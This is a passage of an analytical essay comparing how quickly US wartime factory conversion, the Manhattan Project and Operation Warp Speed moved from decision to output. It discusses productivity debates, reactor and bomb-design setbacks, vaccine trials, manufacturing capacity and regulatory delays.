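His 2018 draft put the decline at only 0.55 percent a year. Almost all of the difference comes from capital. The draft left out government-owned factories and so estimated that capital grew by 3.9 percent a year. The result therefore depends heavily on how much those factories should count. Some of them were of little use after the war, so the fall to 1948 reflects their peacetime value more than how well they worked during the war.

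Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity fell 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. He considers these figures less certain because the government controlled prices and nobody knows what a bomber would have sold for on an open market.

His argument and the learning curves can both be right. A factory may need fewer hours for each successive B-24, then switch to the B-29 and start again at a much higher cost. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average. The switch did not reduce productivity if a B-29 had the bombing capacity of three B-24s, but if it had the capacity of only two, each unit of capacity became 50 percent more expensive, even though costs were falling on both production lines.

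Robert Gordon, another economic historian, disagrees with Field and calls the wartime economy a miracle. The dispute matters less for speed, because Field accepts that output surged. He attributes the surge to more labor and capital rather than better use of them. He says that in 1942 companies hoarded scarce materials and production kept stopping and starting. If so, a better-run program could have produced more from the same resources.

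Field himself is reluctant to draw that conclusion. Asked whether the country could have mobilized faster in 1942 and 1943, he replies that it is hard to see how. *Industrial Mobilization* says that output at the 1943 peak "could have been even higher". Neither estimates how much time better management would have saved.

### The role of slack

In 1940 about one American worker in seven was still unemployed, counting people in government relief jobs, and many factories had idle machines. This spare capacity let the country make more weapons and more cars at the same time for a year and a half.

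The unemployment figures understate how much capacity was unused. Field argues in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026) that technology advanced so much in the 1930s that the economy could have produced far more in 1941 than in 1929.

Economic slack also slowed mobilization. Companies with idle plants and recent memories of bankruptcy were reluctant to build new plants, so the government had to pay for them. A booming economy might have had fewer spare workers but more willing investors.

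By late 1941 the economy was close to full employment. Most aircraft were built after that, so the surge did not need a continuous supply of idle workers. People worked longer hours, women and teenagers took factory jobs, and the halt in car production freed metal and machinery. But many of the plants had been built earlier, when labor and steel were still easy to find. Building them while also producing at full output would have been harder.

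### Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union

Britain started earlier, in 1936, when its Air Ministry began paying car makers to build and run "shadow factories" that would make aircraft and engines alongside the existing industry. British aircraft output rose from about 2,800 in 1938 to 15,000 in 1940, doubling about every ten months.

One of these factories, a huge new plant at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, followed much the same course as Willow Run. The car maker Lord Nuffield agreed in 1938 to produce Spitfires there, but by May 1940 the plant had not delivered any. The government gave control to Vickers, whose subsidiary had designed the plane, and the first ten came out in June, finished partly with parts and workers from Vickers' own works. The plant eventually built more than half of all Spitfires. In both countries, a company experienced in mass production but not in aircraft took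 18 months to two years to deliver its first plane.

Germany's arms output rose steeply after 1941. Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb, in a paper on this "armament miracle", examined annual audits of six firms and traced the growth in aircraft production to decisions made before the war, though the armaments minister, Albert Speer, usually gets the credit for the rise in arms output. The government had introduced fixed-price contracts in 1937 and told producers in 1938 to concentrate on a few types. Output then grew continuously as firms gained experience and added capital. As in the United States, the increase looks sudden only when measured from a late starting date.

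The Soviet Union had much less time. Germany invaded on June 22, 1941, and two days later Soviet leaders set up a council to move industry east. By the end of the year, the council had moved more than 1,500 enterprises by rail, most of them to the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. The main tank works in Kharkov went to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, where workers completed 25 T-34 tanks about ten weeks after the last train left.

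The Soviet tank factory restarted faster than any other factory in these cases, but its workers already knew how to build the tank. They brought machines and finished parts with them and moved into an existing railcar factory. Much of the country's other production stopped. Soviet national income fell by roughly a third between 1940 and 1942, while aircraft output more than doubled. A government can expand arms production without spare capacity, at least for a time, if it is willing to let civilians go hungry.

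### Conversion without slack or warning

None of these countries converted its factories with full employment, an unfamiliar product and no preparation all at once. The Soviet Union had no time to prepare for the move but was already familiar with the product. The United States had little slack left by 1942 but had been preparing for a year and a half.

Historians could still use American records to separate these effects. The government kept dates for plant contracts, construction and deliveries, so they could compare plants ordered before the labor market tightened with similar plants ordered afterward. If the later plants took just as long to build, slack probably mattered little for build time. The comparison would need to allow for what builders had learned from the earlier plants, since that could hide the effect of shortages.

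Products that nobody had planned before Pearl Harbor would show how much the early designs sped up war production. One example is the DUKW, an amphibious truck. General Motors began work on it in the spring of 1942 and had a prototype running within two months, largely because it started from a truck it already made. A product that wasn't based on an existing one would be a better guide to how fast factories could start making humanoid robots.

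A trial would provide the most direct evidence. Wanek describes a proposed Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network, which would sign up American companies to switch to defense work when called upon. He considers its $131 million budget too small to add much capacity, but it might pay for a few unannounced exercises. Officials could give a busy manufacturer a design it had never seen, then measure how long it took to produce the first unit that passed inspection and the thousandth. The manufacturer would still have regular customers, so the government would have to decide in advance whose orders could wait.

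## How far the Manhattan Project compressed research

American war factories mostly produced things that engineers had already designed. The Manhattan Project also had to do research, so it is a better test of whether an emergency can speed up science. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission, in which uranium nuclei split roughly in half after absorbing neutrons. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb six years and seven months later, in the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

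For much of that time the American government was hardly trying. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working on a bomb. The government's first grant, four months later, was $6,000.

### How long the decision took

Roosevelt approved the project in stages, so decision time could end at any of several dates.

| Step | Date | Months since fission | Months until Trinity |
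|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of research and development only | October 9, 1941 | 34 | 45 |
| Tentative approval of a bomb | January 19, 1942 | 37 | 42 |
| Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District | August 13, 1942 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval of full-scale plants | December 28, 1942 | 48 | 31 |

In October 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible and what it would cost, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush was to ask for permission again before starting production. By that month, 43 percent of the time between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test had passed.

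The December 1942 approval best fits the definition of a funded commitment, and by that date the share was 61 percent. That figure slightly overstates the delay, because crews were already preparing a site in Tennessee. In *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, Gosling (2010) regards the December approval as inevitable after the earlier steps.

On the strict count, build time was 31 months. Scale-up time was only 24 days, from the Trinity test to the bombing of Nagasaki on August 9, because the plants that made the bombs' fuel were already in full production before the test. Most programs would do much of that work after the first working output.

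### The British calculation

The slow start had a scientific cause. In March 1940, American physicists showed that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form that makes up one in every 140 atoms of natural uranium. Slow neutrons can run a power plant, but a bomb that relied on them would blow itself apart before much of its uranium had split. A bomb needed fast neutrons, and nobody had enough purified uranium-235 to test whether fast neutrons would sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others.

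In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told Bush that a bomb could not be ready before 1945. The date turned out to be right, but the committee had considered only slow neutrons and gave Bush no reason to expect a usable weapon.

Two months later Bush received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* explains that the committee built on calculations by two refugee physicists, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, which showed that fast neutrons could sustain the chain reaction. The committee concluded that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The draft also gave officials a production plan from scientists they trusted.

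James Conant, Bush's deputy, had argued for shelving uranium work until after the war, but in September 1941 he said that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got" (quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Moving Forward*, 2014).

The MAUD report was much less reliable about methods. It recommended one way of making the fuel and dismissed four others, three of which eventually contributed to the bombs.

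Americans had been in touch with the committee since the autumn of 1940, and its main argument rested on theory that someone in the United States could have worked out earlier. Better thinking might have saved a year or so, because this part of the delay was not caused by a natural limit or by too many veto points. This gives some support to people who expect AI to beat wartime speeds. But the time saved would have been in making decisions, and the plants would still have needed building.

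### How the project saved time

A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium, which forms when the common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Separating the two kinds of uranium is hard because they are chemically identical and differ only slightly in weight. The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. Gaseous diffusion repeatedly pushes uranium gas through barriers with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. A centrifuge spins the gas.

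In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders couldn't tell which of these three methods, or the reactor, would work first, so they recommended pushing all four toward production. They dropped the centrifuge that November because parts of the test machine kept failing.

None of the remaining enrichment methods produced enough enriched uranium on its own. In 1944 the project added another, thermal diffusion, which the Navy had been developing separately. According to the Department of Energy, the two diffusion plants then enriched the uranium slightly and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. An electromagnetic separator can process only a limited number of atoms a day, so doubling the share of uranium-235 in its feed from 0.7 to 1.4 percent roughly doubles the amount of uranium-235 it collects. The project's leaders had funded the methods as competing alternatives, but the methods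 proved more useful together.

The project also relied on overlapping research, design and construction. On December 1, 1942, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plants, one day before Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, builders broke ground for the electromagnetic plant a month before engineers settled its design. They started the main gaseous diffusion building before anyone could make a working version of the barrier it needed.

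Some of this haste caused delays later. The electromagnetic plant was built without a pilot plant, and in December 1943 Groves had to shut down its first section because the magnet coils were shorting out. The first four sections did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant might have revealed the faults sooner but would itself have taken months, so skipping it may still have saved time.

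Groves could usually get materials first. Berg and Ho note that the project had an AAA priority rating. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver. The government also made the Aluminum Company of America interrupt production of bomber wing parts, because the company owned the only machine that could make the 50-foot tubes for the plutonium reactors.

Giving the project such high priority worked partly because it was small compared with the whole war effort. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) puts its cost at a little under 1 percent of American war spending. A government can't give everything that kind of priority, as the armed services found in 1942 when they issued too many top priority ratings.

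One manager, Groves, had authority over the whole project. Before he took over in September 1942, another officer had put off buying the Tennessee site, and nobody could settle disputes between the Army and the scientists. Groves moved to acquire the site within two days. In October he gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose a reactor design, telling them that a wrong decision was better than none.

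Secrecy removed most of the remaining opportunities to block the project. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how Roosevelt paid for the early research from funds he controlled, and how officials turned away members of Congress who asked questions. Few people could object when the cost reached five times Bush's estimate of December 1942. Groves could act quickly because almost nobody outside the project could stop him, but a democracy might not want to give a manager that freedom in peacetime.

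### Spare channels at Hanford

In early 1943, the government took land around Hanford, Washington, for the plutonium plants and moved about 1,500 residents. DuPont began construction that March. Workers were hard to recruit and many soon left, but by the summer of 1944 the site had a population of 50,000. Hanford's first reactor started a chain reaction on September 26, 1944, about which the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* notes that construction had begun 18 months earlier. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor* gives the reactor's design power as more than a million times that of Fermi's reactor.

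Within hours the new reactor began to shut itself down. A reactor keeps running only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays within hours into xenon-135, a strong absorber of the neutrons that cause fission. As xenon built up, the average fell below one and the reaction stopped. Once enough of the xenon had decayed, the reactor started again. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect.

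More fuel would raise *k*, but only if the reactor had room for it. Bankoff, who had worked on the reactor, recalled in a letter to *Physics Today*, "Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up" (2004), that the physicists' calculations called for about 1,500 fuel channels. DuPont's Hood Worthington had added a third more, as chemical engineers normally did, for a total of about 2,000. The reactor needed about 1,950 to run steadily, which was 30 percent more than the physicists had calculated and just within Worthington's margin.

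Bankoff says that without the spare channels, the reactor would have been inoperable behind its thick shielding, though some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. Even with the channels, xenon delayed production by several months, and the first plutonium left for the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in early February 1945.

The episode is good evidence that a program can skip tests more safely if it builds in a large margin for problems the tests would have found. But nobody had chosen the margin with xenon in mind, and a slightly stronger effect would have exceeded it.

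### A failed design at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, first planned to fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, as in a gun, so that together they would be large enough to explode. In the summer of 1944, tests showed that plutonium from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge contained too much plutonium-240, a form that releases neutrons on its own. Those neutrons would start the chain reaction early, and the two pieces would melt before they came together.

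On July 17 the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun. The only alternative was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing this idea as a low-priority project, and the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested improvements in late 1943. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, reorganized it around implosion. He put Robert Bacher in charge of designing the device and George Kistiakowsky in charge of the explosives.

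The Department of Energy reports that Groves gave the Army a new timetable on August 7, 1944. He promised implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well, and a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945. The Trinity test, which used implosion, took place just over two weeks after the second quarter ended.

The laboratory could recover within a year because it had kept working on a weaker idea and could move its best people to it quickly. It also had early warning, because the project had skipped some other pilot plants but not the Oak Ridge reactor. Samples from that reactor revealed the problem more than six months before Hanford shipped any plutonium. Had the laboratory waited for Hanford's plutonium, the implosion bomb would probably not have been ready before the war ended.

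### What the money bought

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the total cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. It puts peak-year spending at 0.4 percent of GDP, a figure Aschenbrenner also uses. That may be slightly low, because the report treats 1946 as the peak, while the Department of Energy puts spending at $100 million a month by mid-1944. A full year at that rate would have been about half a percent of GDP.

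The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, nearly one American in a thousand. Wellerstein points out that Oak Ridge and Hanford received around 80 percent of the money and Los Alamos only 4 percent. Most of the effort therefore went into engineering and construction, which makes the project weaker evidence about the speed of science than its reputation suggests.

### Germany, the Soviet Union and Apollo

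German scientists discovered fission and had an organized uranium program by 1940, but their government never committed the resources to build a bomb. In early 1942, German army officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. They were probably right, since the far larger American project did not produce one until two months after Germany surrendered.

| Program | Full commitment | First success | Months |
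|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb | December 1942 | July 1945 | 31 |
| Soviet bomb | August 1945 | August 1949 | 48 |
| Apollo moon landing | May 1961 | July 1969 | 98 |

The Soviet Union took 17 months longer than the United States to build a bomb, even though its spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, Hiroshima had proved that such weapons worked, and it had been doing its own research since 1943. It was slower largely because the war had ruined much of its industry and it had to find and mine enough uranium. Historians usually estimate that spying saved it a year or two. Once a country knew that a bomb was possible, its industry seems to have affected its speed more than any remaining secrets did.

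Apollo's spending peaked at the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's, and its total cost was more than four times as high, but it took three times as long. NASA had to bring its astronauts home alive, so it flew test missions before attempting a landing, whereas the Army Air Forces dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test of the design. Kennedy had also set the end of the decade as the deadline, so Apollo's schedule doesn't show how quickly NASA could have reached the Moon.

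### What transfers to other projects

Energy research received about $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, in 2008 dollars. That matched Apollo's annual average and exceeded the Manhattan Project's $4 billion a year, but most observers consider the energy programs less successful. The Congressional Research Service attributes much of the difference to the Manhattan Project having one goal and one customer, the government. The energy programs were meant to provide energy that was cheap, clean and varied in source, and private companies had to be willing to buy the results.

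The bomb also didn't have to compete on price, unlike synthetic fuel, which worked but failed commercially when oil became cheap. Groves's methods suit a project with a single buyer who cares more about time than cost, such as a weapon or perhaps a vaccine in a pandemic, but are less suited to a product that millions of people have to choose.

The Manhattan Project also started from a known physical principle, though not a fully proven one. *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the history of Los Alamos, says that in April 1943 it was still possible, though extremely unlikely, that the basic physics would rule out an efficient explosion. A proposed AI Manhattan Project could provide a single customer, but researchers disagree about whether the field already has a known principle equivalent to fission.

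### When nobody knows the principle

The years before 1938 are a better guide to that kind of research. Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realizing it. Scientists in several countries spent the next four years trying to identify what he had made, and many assumed it was a new element heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken apart, but hardly anyone followed this up. Having several laboratories work on the problem helped little while most of them shared the same assumption. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, and a government that wanted it then might have asked him for advice.

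A simple model shows what evidence would help. Suppose each team has a chance λ of finding the principle in any year, but only after a period *T₀* in which the field lacks some instrument or idea that every team needs. With *n* independent teams, the average wait is

*T* = *T₀* + 1/(*n*λ).

Suppose no team can succeed before *T₀* years, and after that each team has an independent chance λ of succeeding each year. If *T₀* is 5 years and λ is 5 percent, one team takes 25 years on average and ten teams take 7. If *T₀* is 20 years and λ is 20 percent, one team again takes 25 years, but ten teams take 20.5. We can't distinguish these cases using records of single teams. We can't use the Manhattan Project either, because its teams began after the principle was known.

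A research funder could test whether assigning more teams to a problem speeds up research. It would choose several dozen unsolved problems that experts expect to take a few years, and agree in advance on what would count as a solution. It would then randomly assign one team to some problems and ten to others, with the same budget for each team. The results would have to include problems that nobody solved. If ten teams usually finished much sooner, parallel funding would be worth trying on harder problems. If they mostly stalled at the same point, the research would need something other than more teams.

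## How far Operation Warp Speed compressed vaccine regulation

Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or longer, according to GAO. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. General Groves could build his plants almost without outside approval, but vaccine makers had to satisfy a regulator, so Operation Warp Speed is a better guide than the Manhattan Project to how fast a regulated industry can move.

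| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | January 10 | 0 |
| Moderna's vaccine enters its first human trial | March 16 | 66 |
| Government announces Operation Warp Speed | May 15 | 126 |
| Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials | July 27 | 199 |
| Pfizer announces that its vaccine works | November 9 | 304 |
| FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | December 11 | 336 |

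The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine a week later. Counting from the release of the virus's genetic sequence, decision time was about four months and build time about seven. Scale-up took another four to five months, until manufacturers had delivered 300 million doses in the United States around the end of April 2021. The seven-month figure understates how long the work took, because companies started before the government announced Operation Warp Speed. By then, Moderna's first trial had been running for two months, and a federal agency had promised the company up to $483 million in April 2020.

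### What the companies did differently

Companies usually test a vaccine in animals and then in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 typically has fewer than 100 volunteers, phase 2 has up to a few hundred, and phase 3 can have several thousand or more. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that companies tend to finish one stage before starting the next partly to limit their losses. Later stages cost more, and each result helps a company decide whether to pay for the next one.

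In 2020 the vaccine companies overlapped the stages of testing. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 had done so before completing phase 1. At least half of the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and either relied on data from earlier vaccines of the same type or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. One company told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before moving to phase 3, but that this time the review took three weeks.

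Those six months were a choice, though often a sensible one. Because most vaccine candidates fail, a company not facing an emergency has good reason to wait for the data before paying for a trial with thousands of volunteers.

Warp Speed also backed six candidates that used three technologies. Moderna's and Pfizer's messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that cause the body's cells to produce a protein from the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Two other candidates delivered the instructions inside a harmless virus, and two contained the protein itself. Only the protein method had already been used in licensed vaccines, according to GAO. But the two protein candidates were the furthest behind in January 2021, so a program that had funded only that method would have been much slower.

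### What the FDA still required

In December 2020 the FDA issued emergency use authorizations for both vaccines instead of licensing them. These authorizations temporarily allow people to use an unlicensed medical product during a declared emergency. The law requires evidence that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. For COVID-19 vaccines the FDA asked for considerably more, including phase 3 results that showed safety and effectiveness in "a clear and compelling manner".

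Moderna's trial randomly assigned about 30,000 people to the vaccine or a placebo, and Pfizer's did the same with about 44,000. Each vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. An ordinary license application typically includes at least six months of safety data for everyone in the trial, though GAO notes that most side effects appear within six weeks.

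The large trials finished quickly largely because so many people were catching the virus. A trial like these ends when enough participants have fallen ill to compare the two groups. If *N* people take part, half of them receive a placebo, a share *r* of unprotected people fall ill each month and the vaccine prevents a share *e* of cases, the time needed to see *E* cases is about

*t* = *E* / [(*N*/2) × *r* × (2 − *e*)].

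A trial with 30,000 participants and a 95 percent effective vaccine would record 150 cases in about two months if 0.5 percent of unprotected people fell ill each month. If the virus were a tenth as common, it would take 19 months. Researchers testing Zika vaccines ran into this problem when that epidemic faded in 2017. A government can pay for a larger trial, but it can't raise the infection rate in an ordinary trial, where participants aren't deliberately infected.

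### Making doses before approval

At-risk manufacturing means building production lines and making doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. Companies normally wait for the trial results. This delays large-scale vaccination by at least six months after approval, according to *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021). Building early is a form of concurrency, which Groves also used at Oak Ridge.

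A simple calculation shows when the gamble pays. Suppose a plant costs *c*, the vaccine has a chance *p* of working, and building early brings vaccination forward by *t* months, each worth *b*. Someone who waits pays for the plant only if the vaccine works, so building early adds (1 − *p*)*c* to the expected cost. It pays whenever

*p* × *b* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

With a 20 percent chance of success, a $1 billion plant and three months saved, building early is worthwhile if *b* exceeds about $1.3 billion a month. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) uses $1 trillion a month as a conservative figure for the pandemic's worldwide harm. The plant would be worth building early if it removed about 0.13 percent of that harm.

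Companies would not take this risk on their own because they could collect so little of the benefit. Castillo and colleagues estimated that annual capacity to make one course of vaccine was worth more than $5,800, while manufacturers were selling courses for $6 to $40. The American government made up part of the difference by paying for production lines and ordering doses in advance. GAO found that the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines by the end of 2020.

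Funding did not immediately produce enough doses. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million, about a fifth of the program's goal of 300 million and about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had agreed to supply by the end of March. The program had not missed a deadline, because its goal called only for initial doses by January.

Most vaccine plants were already busy with other products before the pandemic, and few had spare lines for filling vials. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week, and struggled to find experienced managers. The government gave priority ratings to 18 supply contracts, sped up visas for foreign technicians and lent 16 Defense Department staff to two plants to check quality. The ratings could help only to a limited extent because much of the world wanted the same glass vials.

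### How much the program sped things up

The ten years it usually takes to develop a vaccine include a search for a workable design. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled on theirs by January 13, 2020, three days after the virus's genetic sequence was published, because most of the research had already been done.

Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania had shown in 2005 how to alter RNA chemically so it would not set off a damaging immune reaction. Other researchers had learned to wrap RNA in tiny particles of fat that carry it into cells. After a different coronavirus, MERS, emerged in 2012, scientists at the NIH and several universities studied the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The protein shifts shape easily, but by 2017 the scientists had found two small changes that hold it in the form the immune system needs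 to recognize. Moderna and Pfizer both used those changes in their COVID-19 vaccines.

Comparing ten years with eleven months therefore exaggerates what an emergency program can do. If the virus had come from an unfamiliar family, or had evaded the immune system as HIV does, the same money would have sped up development much less. As with the atomic bomb, the government could speed up the engineering because researchers had already spent years on the science.

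Pfizer's experience raises further doubts about how much Warp Speed's development money mattered. The company took none of it, but in July 2020 it accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and finished a week after Pfizer.

Pfizer could afford to risk its own money, unlike Moderna, which had never sold a product. Pfizer also had help from a guaranteed American order and from up to €375 million that the German government provided to its partner, BioNTech. The United States would probably have had an authorized vaccine that December even without Warp Speed's development funding. But it would have had far fewer doses, because Moderna supplied roughly half of those Americans received that winter.

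### Could it have been faster?

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the virus. They can learn whether a vaccine works from perhaps a hundred people in a few weeks, instead of waiting for thousands to be exposed by chance. The advocacy group 1Day Sooner signed up tens of thousands of willing volunteers in 2020. Its supporters argued that society lets people donate a kidney to a stranger, so it should let healthy young adults accept a similar risk to end a pandemic.

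Critics replied that, at least until June 2020, doctors had no proven treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. They also doubted that results from healthy people in their twenties would apply to people in their eighties, who needed the vaccine most. Regulators would still have wanted a safety trial with thousands of people.

A challenge trial also takes time to prepare, because researchers have to grow a pure supply of the virus and find a dose that reliably infects people. Britain announced such a study in October 2020 and exposed its first volunteers to the virus in March 2021. About half of the 36 volunteers caught it, and none became seriously ill. The study was meant only to find the right dose, and several vaccines were already in use by then. If the work had begun in early 2020, a challenge trial of a vaccine might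 have saved much of the three and a half months between the start of the large trials and Pfizer's result.

Few doses would have been ready that summer. But Athey and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccinating the first 20 percent of a population achieves 80 percent of the reduction in deaths if those people are chosen well. Even a few million early doses for nursing homes would have saved many lives, if regulators had accepted so little evidence for such frail people.

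Shorter safety follow-up would have saved less time. Pfizer announced its result on November 9 and had the required two months of safety data less than two weeks later. The FDA then took three weeks to decide, partly because of the public meeting that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss. Britain authorized the same vaccine nine days before the FDA did. Pfizer had also dropped a plan to check its results after 32 cases, following discussions with the FDA, which may have delayed the vaccine by another couple of weeks.

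Longer follow-up would not have caught the rarest side effects either. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that it affects fewer than about one in 5,000. Detecting rarer reactions takes more participants. The better argument for the two-month rule was public trust. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they would probably or definitely get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May to 51 percent in September, when many suspected the White House of wanting a vaccine before the election. Fewer people might have agreed to take a vaccine authorized in October.

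Expanding manufacturing capacity offered the largest gain. If capacity limits supply, doubling it halves the time needed to vaccinate everyone. Castillo and colleagues estimated that with capacity for 3 billion courses a year, vaccinating 70 percent of people would take 11.5 months in rich countries and 23 months worldwide. With capacity for 5 billion, it would take 7.5 and 14.4 months.

Athey and colleagues report that Warp Speed spent $18 billion on six candidates, more than GAO counted through the end of 2020. They also report that, under the model in Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), *Preparing for a Pandemic*, it would have been better to spend more than three times as much on 27 candidates. Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists involved, recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that the group recommended investing $100 billion or more in rich countries and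 met "sticker shock" wherever it went.

Twenty-seven candidates would have been mostly insurance, since two of the six worked at the first attempt. They would also have shared a risk because, according to GAO, every COVID-19 vaccine targeted the same spike protein. More plants for the leading candidates would have been more useful, if anyone could have equipped them. Some commentators said all feasible capacity was already in use, and Castillo and colleagues reasonably replied that governments should test this by asking companies for bids. But GAO's evidence on vials, chemicals and managers suggests that the extra billions would have bought less in the first few months than the model assumes. A new plant can also fail, as Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant did when it spoiled millions of doses.

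Advance orders sped up supply for whoever placed them. Rich countries' orders tied up most of the early output and left the poorest countries waiting, according to *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines*. COVAX, the international program meant to supply those countries, needed $6.4 billion for manufacturing and related preparations before the end of 2020 and did not raise it in time, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. More capacity would have helped the poorest countries most, because they were the last to be supplied.

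Governments could also have stretched the doses they had. At the end of 2020, Britain postponed second doses for up to 12 weeks so that more people could have a first one. The FDA refused to do the same because nearly everyone in the trials had received the second dose on schedule, and nobody knew how long one dose would protect people. Companies had also gathered little evidence on smaller doses. One told GAO that it had skipped the search for the minimum effective dose to save time, and might be using more vaccine per person than it needed to. If so, it had saved time developing the vaccine but needed more time to produce enough of it.

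### Tests and treatments

Emergency use authorization, which let Americans use vaccines early, had earlier delayed their access to tests. University and hospital laboratories can ordinarily develop their own tests without asking the FDA, but once the government declared a COVID-19 emergency in early February 2020, they needed this authorization.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first emergency use authorization for a COVID-19 test to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on February 4, 2020, and the CDC sent test kits to state laboratories. Within days, many laboratories found that one component gave unreliable results, which the CDC later traced to contamination and a design flaw. Other laboratories had working tests or could have made them, but until February 29 they could not start testing before the FDA had reviewed their applications. The United States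 spent more than three weeks of a fast-growing epidemic with hardly any testing.

South Korea confirmed its first case on the same day as the United States, January 20. Its officials met test makers a week later, authorized a commercial test on February 4, and had tested tens of thousands of people by the end of the month. South Korea also used emergency authorizations, under a system it had set up after a MERS outbreak in 2015, so the legal procedure can't explain the American delay. Korean officials had arranged for several companies to supply tests, while the United States depended on one public agency getting its test right. No natural limit caused the American delay, so it is one of the clearest cases of a delay that better preparation would have avoided.

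Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how much faster a regulated system can test treatments without lowering its standards. Two Oxford researchers, Peter Horby and Martin Landray, enrolled their first patient on March 19, 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. Doctors at 176 hospitals entered a patient's details in a short online form, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care or to one of several existing drugs. The researchers used National Health Service records to count deaths within 28 days.

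On June 16, less than three months after the first patient joined the trial, its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29 percent of those who received it died, compared with 41 percent of those who did not. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit. The trial could move faster than any vaccine program because the drugs were already in hospital pharmacies and deaths came quickly. Every country had these advantages, but few used them as well. FDA officials later calculated that only about 5 percent of patient groups in COVID-19 drug trials worldwide were in randomized trials large enough to give a clear answer.

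The FDA had tried a quicker route with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted. It issued an emergency authorization on March 28 based on very weak evidence and withdrew it on June 15, ten days after Britain's RECOVERY trial reported that the drug did not help.

### The canceled mRNA projects

In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 federal mRNA contracts, worth about $500 million, as BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026) reports. Most were for vaccines against respiratory infections. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said mRNA vaccines did not protect well against those infections and that the money would go to "safer, broader vaccine platforms". Bill Moss, head of the International Vaccine Access Center, called the decision tragic because manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines very quickly when a virus mutates.

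Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, gave a different reason in February 2026. He said the companies had made more than $50 billion from their mRNA vaccines and could pay for their own research. His argument is reasonable for a seasonal flu vaccine, which people buy every year, but much weaker for a vaccine against a virus that may never spread, which has no customers until an emergency begins. If companies don't do that research, the next program will have to start with less of it done than Warp Speed had.

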